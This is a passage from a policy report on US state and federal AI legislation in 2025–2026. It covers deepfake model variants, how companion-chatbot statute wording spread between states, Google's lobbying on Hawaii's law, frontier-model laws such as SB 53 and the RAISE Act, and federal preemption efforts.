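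Others have since retrained such models to depict particular people, usually without the original developer's involvement. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to produce deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making a variant can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

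Researchers have tried to build watermarks into a model's weights, so that there is no separate watermarking code to delete. Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, retrained the last stage of an image model so that every picture it generated carried a hidden signature. They could identify more than 90% of these pictures after cropping them to a tenth of their content, with a false alarm rate below one in a million. Later work showed that further retraining removes the signature with little loss of image quality. Anyone able to train a model on a neighbor's photographs could probably do this too.

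A state can't expect the developer to fix copies of a model that are already in circulation. From January 2027, California's AB 853 instead bars websites that offer model weights for download from knowingly providing a system that fails to add the required disclosures. Hugging Face, the largest such site, would have to remove a model once it knew about the failure, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

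## Copying by other states, and federal attempts to override state law

A frontier developer can maintain a separate version of its assistant for one state. If twenty states pass similar laws, it will probably follow the same rules everywhere, but it will ask Congress for a single rule if those states pass twenty different laws. The effect of any one statute therefore depends partly on how much of it other states copy and whether the federal government lets them.

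### How the chatbot wording traveled

Statutes don't cite the laws they copy, so shared distinctive wording is the best evidence of copying. The California Legislature's *SB243* covers AI with a "natural language interface that provides adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". Five months after California's governor signed it, the Washington State Legislature passed a definition with the same phrase, followed by the same mention of "anthropomorphic features". Washington's definition omits California's words about social needs but keeps most of the rest.

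The Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes its definition from New York, repeating almost word for word the New York State Senate's three-part test: memory of earlier sessions, unprompted emotional questions, and continuing dialogue about personal matters. Oregon's definition is also close to New York's. But Hawaii left out New York's exclusions, so a developer there can't avoid coverage by showing that it designed and marketed its assistant for research or office work.

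Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska share a third, broad definition covering any public service that mainly simulates conversation. Eichen and Leong do not trace it to any of these models.

JCOTS, the Virginia commission, named seven states whose proposals followed California's SB 243, but judging by the definitions, only Washington's clearly did. California's exemptions spread further, and states that disagreed about what a chatbot law should cover still copied much the same list. SB 243 exempts office bots used for, among other things, "analysis related to source information", an odd phrase that few drafters would choose independently. Washington's law repeats it, as does Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which defines a chatbot quite differently. Idaho also exempts video game characters in nearly California's words, and Oregon exempts them in similar ones.

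A provision dropped in one state can also become law in another. California's legislature removed a limit on rewards given at unpredictable intervals from SB 243 before passing it. Hawaii's law bans such rewards when the operator knows that the user is a minor.

But matching wording doesn't always mean direct copying. California and Hawaii both define AI as an "engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of ...", and so does SB 53, California's frontier-model law. All three use wording that California adapted for its statutes in 2024 from a definition by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

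Legislative records add some support. *SB 1546 Staff Measure Summary* (Hart, 2026), which briefed Oregon senators on the state's chatbot bill, listed earlier action in Illinois, Nevada, New York, Utah and California. It linked to the text of SB 243, so the senators at least had access to the California law.

### Google's amendments in Hawaii

Companies also carry wording from state to state. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's law in structure but were easier on companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed inside another service. The bills also limited who could sue and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child.

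Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's part in writing them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". NPR's September investigation, which McQue reported, concluded that Google was helping to draft such laws around the country.

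Hawaii's February hearing papers, published as the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), give more detail on what Google wanted and why. In them, Nahelani Parsons of Google supports SB 3001 but asks for amendments. Google wanted reminders every three hours instead of every hour, to match California and New York. It wanted the law to apply only to people with accounts, saying a company could not meet the requirements for anyone else. It also wanted to exclude AI built into other products, such as the AI in Google Maps and the Gemini feature that summarizes documents in Google Docs.

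Aidgentic, a small firm that builds automation on other companies' models, was the only company to oppose the bill. Its chief operating officer, Coltrane Kubo, argued that the firms that train models control how safe those models are, and that a business renting a model can't guarantee what the model will write. Kubo wanted liability to fall on model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

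The committees adopted the three-hour interval. The Hawaii State Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026) explains the amendments partly as bringing the bill into "parity with other states" and doesn't credit Google. Not every change that softened the bill came from Google. The state attorney general's office had recommended deleting a ban on statements that simulate emotional dependence, because it thought the ban was vague and open to a First Amendment challenge.

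In March, Google asked the Senate's judiciary committee to reword a clause on model developers, according to papers published as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Google's version would protect a developer from liability if a system that "a third party" had built on its model violated the law. The final law contains nearly the same sentence, although Kubo had asked for the opposite.

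Google did not get everything it wanted. In April, House and Senate negotiators replaced the definition it had supported with New York's (Hawaii State Legislature, *Conference Committee Rep*, 2026). They also required hourly reminders for known minors, unless the product displays a permanent notice. On July 14, Governor Green told legislators that he had signed the bill as Act 248 (*Gov. Msg. No. 1350*, 2026).

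The change of definition may still have helped Google. The text Google preferred would have covered the Gemini app, which plainly simulates conversation. Under the final text, Hawaii must show that Gemini asks unprompted emotional questions, and the law protects only people with an account.

Hawaii's law also creates no private right of action, and provides that nothing in it shall "support a private right of action under any other law". A family in Hawaii suing over a suicide would therefore struggle to use the law to prove negligence, whereas a family in California might be able to use SB 243 that way. If other states copy that clause, courts will have fewer chatbot statutes to use in negligence cases.

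### Assistants inside other products

The exemption Google wanted for Maps and Docs makes sense for those products because few people use them to discuss personal matters. But Idaho's version exempts any "feature within another software application" that is not itself a conversational AI service, regardless of what users can discuss with it.

When Idaho's law takes effect in July 2027, Google will have duties to a 15-year-old in the state who talks about her loneliness to the Gemini app. If she has the same conversation with Meta's assistant inside Instagram, Meta can argue that the assistant is exempt because it is only a feature of a social network. xAI could make the same argument for Grok inside X, but not for the separate Grok app. OpenAI gains the least from the exemption because its main product is a chatbot.

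Idaho's attorney general could reply that an assistant with its own window and millions of its own users is a separate service. The wording allows that argument, and no court is known to have considered it.

Idaho and Hawaii also share the rule that a company must have "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that such provisions were a "technical loophole". Bagchi worried instead that companies would feel obliged to check everyone's age and collect more data to do so.

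### Laws on nude images and voices

No other state is known to have copied Minnesota's nudification ban. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* notes that Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of such tools, but had not banned the tools outright. Texas's 2025 AI statute, for instance, forbids developing a system with the sole intent of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes, so that provision does not cover general assistants.

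A copy of Minnesota's law would be easy to recognize by two features that another legislature would be unlikely to combine by chance. One is the phrase "access, download or use", quoted in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology*, and the other is the exemption for technical skill described by the Minnesota House Research Department (2026).

It is too early to conclude that other states have rejected a ban on nudification apps. The Minnesota Senate passed its bill 65 to 0 on April 29 (Mithani, 2026, *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps*), when many legislatures had finished for the year or were about to. Most return in January 2027. A federal appeals court has blocked enforcement against xAI, which gives them a reason to add a knowledge requirement or wait for the ruling.

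Tennessee's voice law, the ELVIS Act, has had most of its influence in Washington, D.C. Axios (2025) suggested that the act could inspire other states, and reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee cited it when she urged Congress to pass a similar federal law.

### Where the frontier-model laws came from

The laws on frontier models share few features with the narrow ones. SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs exceed. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold.

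| | Companion chatbot laws | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Whoever offers the chatbot to the public, usually whatever its size | Developers of the largest models |
| What triggers a duty | Offering a companion to users, with extra duties toward minors and people in crisis | Training or releasing a model, or a serious safety incident |
| Harm in view | Self-harm, sexual content, emotional dependence | Catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
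| Who enforces | Attorney general, and in some states injured users | Attorney general |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its yearly audits don't begin until 2028.

The frontier laws and the chatbot laws seem to have separate origins. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and after they reported in 2025, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote the proposal around disclosure. SB 243 came from another senator, Steve Padilla, who pressed colleagues to support it after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, Axios reported. New York passed its first chatbot law as part of the state budget, while the RAISE Act was a separate bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed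 the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, California's frontier law.

JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* covers the RAISE Act and the companion law in one briefing because corporate readers may have to comply with both. Covering them together isn't evidence that legislators modeled one on the other, and no known record shows a frontier-model law borrowing from a law on voices, chatbots or deepfakes.

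There is slightly better evidence of borrowing in the other direction, from frontier-model laws. The temporary audit exemption in California's SB 1119 uses the same $500 million revenue figure as SB 53. That is a round number, so the match could be a coincidence, but the same legislature passed both laws a year apart. SB 1119's risk assessments and audits also require OpenAI to do some of the same kinds of work as a frontier-model law would, though only for risks to children.

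### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's order relies on lawsuits and the threat to withhold broadband money. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the attorney general sets up the task force that brings the suits. The order suggests that some state AI laws unlawfully regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules, and it requires the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous.

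An AI law that treats Californian and out-of-state companies alike is hard to challenge for burdening interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A First Amendment challenge looks more promising, as the election cases have shown.

The order's child-safety exception applies only to the legislation that the White House would propose to Congress, which may not displace state laws on child safety. The parts on lawsuits and grants have no such exception, so the Justice Department could support xAI against Minnesota without breaking the order's terms. Minnesota's law protects adults as well as children in any case. In April, PetaPixel's *Minnesota Passes Landmark Bill to Ban AI Nudification Apps* (2026) had already described fears that the president's order would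 upend the state's rules.

The threat to federal funding has affected state legislation without any court ruling. According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, a Tennessee bill on frontier models lost most of its content after the White House intervened. A broad AI liability bill in Missouri met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funding. The administration let bills protecting children from companion chatbots proceed.

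This pressure pushes legislators toward laws that regulate AI outputs. A state senator who wants to regulate AI would risk a much bigger fight with the White House over a frontier-model bill than over a chatbot bill for children. As a result, frontier developers may have ended up with fewer rules on training and testing but more on what their assistants say to teenagers.

### Preemption in Congress

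Congress came closest to overriding state AI laws in 2025. The House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Blackburn led that effort, and Axios reported that protecting the ELVIS Act was a key reason. In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) described OpenAI, Meta and Google as still pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. An attempt to attach a ban to the annual defense bill failed in December, days before Trump signed his order.

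The federal chatbot bills could also override state law, though on a smaller scale, and one of them, the SAFE BOTs Act, would expressly bar state rules. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, which MultiState says could set national standards for companion chatbots and perhaps displace the state laws. As introduced, it would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification, so it is stricter on minors' access than any of the state laws. Its definition of a companion began with "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs", the phrase used in SB 243.

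The NO FAKES Act has the most carefully drawn preemption clause. The U.S. Senate bill would displace state claims that protect a person's voice or likeness against digital replicas in "an expressive work", such as a song or film. It then makes three exceptions:

- claims about digital replicas under state law that existed on January 2, 2025;
- claims under statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date;
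- claims against suppliers of replica-making products, under state law that existed on January 2, 2025.

The bill would leave Tennessee's tool clause in force, but it would override a copy that another state passed in 2027, at least for songs and films. Developers would therefore face a stricter test in Tennessee and the federal test elsewhere.

It is less clear whether federal law would displace Minnesota's nudification law. The exception for sexually explicit replicas uses a federal definition that covers sexual acts and lascivious display of the genitals, but Minnesota's law also covers breasts and inner thighs. xAI could argue that federal law displaces the ban for a picture of a shirtless senator but not for a pornographic one. Minnesota would answer that its statute protects privacy, not a right in one's likeness.

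### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, the one relevant federal statute already in force, deals with images once they are posted. It made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to offer a way to report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duties.

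Those duties apply mainly to services that primarily provide a forum for users' content, such as X and YouTube. An assistant that sends a picture privately to the person who asked for it probably isn't such a service, so the Act applies more clearly to xAI's sister company X than to Grok. A developer that runs a public feed of generated clips should expect to comply.

The 48-hour deadline limits how far an image spreads, but victims can't sue under the Act, Mithani reports. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let them sue, had passed the Senate twice by spring 2026 but had not reached the House floor.

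### One national rule or many

Companies argue mainly that state laws are costly and inconsistent. Google told Hawaii's senators that differing reminder intervals would create "an unworkable patchwork of laws across the 50 states". Bos (2026), testifying on the same bill for the trade group NetChoice, objected to "a patchwork of overlapping obligations" and thought the definitions could cover products that posed no plausible risk. Bos also thought consumers would bear the cost and some provisions favored incumbents that could absorb the loss. Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress told Bloomberg Government that legislators should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state".

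Supporters of state laws answer that the alternative is often no law. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) describes states acting on chatbots while federal legislation stalled. William Caron, a Hawaii resident who testified for SB 3001, called the legal basis of Trump's order uncertain and urged the state not to be deterred: "Our responsibility is to protect Hawaiʻi's families". As an example of what state law can achieve, Hawaii's legislature cited in its findings a New Mexico jury that in March 2026 ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating that state's consumer-protection laws.

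Eichen and Leong found the twelve chatbot laws "more alike than they are different", and one crisis protocol could probably satisfy most of them. But the definitions and the rules on age may require a company to do different things in different states. Google's success in Hawaii suggests that companies can also get some consistency by lobbying one legislature at a time.

A single national rule could be strict or lenient. Congress could end the patchwork of state laws by adopting California's limits on children's chat time or Idaho's list of exemptions. For developers, much depends on whether Congress sets a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not, because only a maximum would give them the single rule they want.

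### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda. As of early December, Congress was not known to have passed any law broadly overriding state AI laws. Pending bills, including NO FAKES, the GUARD Act and the SAFE BOTs Act, will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

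Party control alone won't decide whether Congress overrides state law. Only one senator voted to keep the ten-year ban in 2025, and seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. Trump can veto a federal bill he thinks is too strict, and Democrats can refuse to pass one that overrides state laws without replacing their protections. A child-safety law is the most likely area of agreement, though its sponsors would still have to decide whether California and New York could set stricter rules.

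The executive order doesn't depend on Congress, so the task force can keep suing and the Commerce Department can keep threatening to withhold grants until a court stops them or a president withdraws the order. The chatbot laws of Washington and Oregon, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets.
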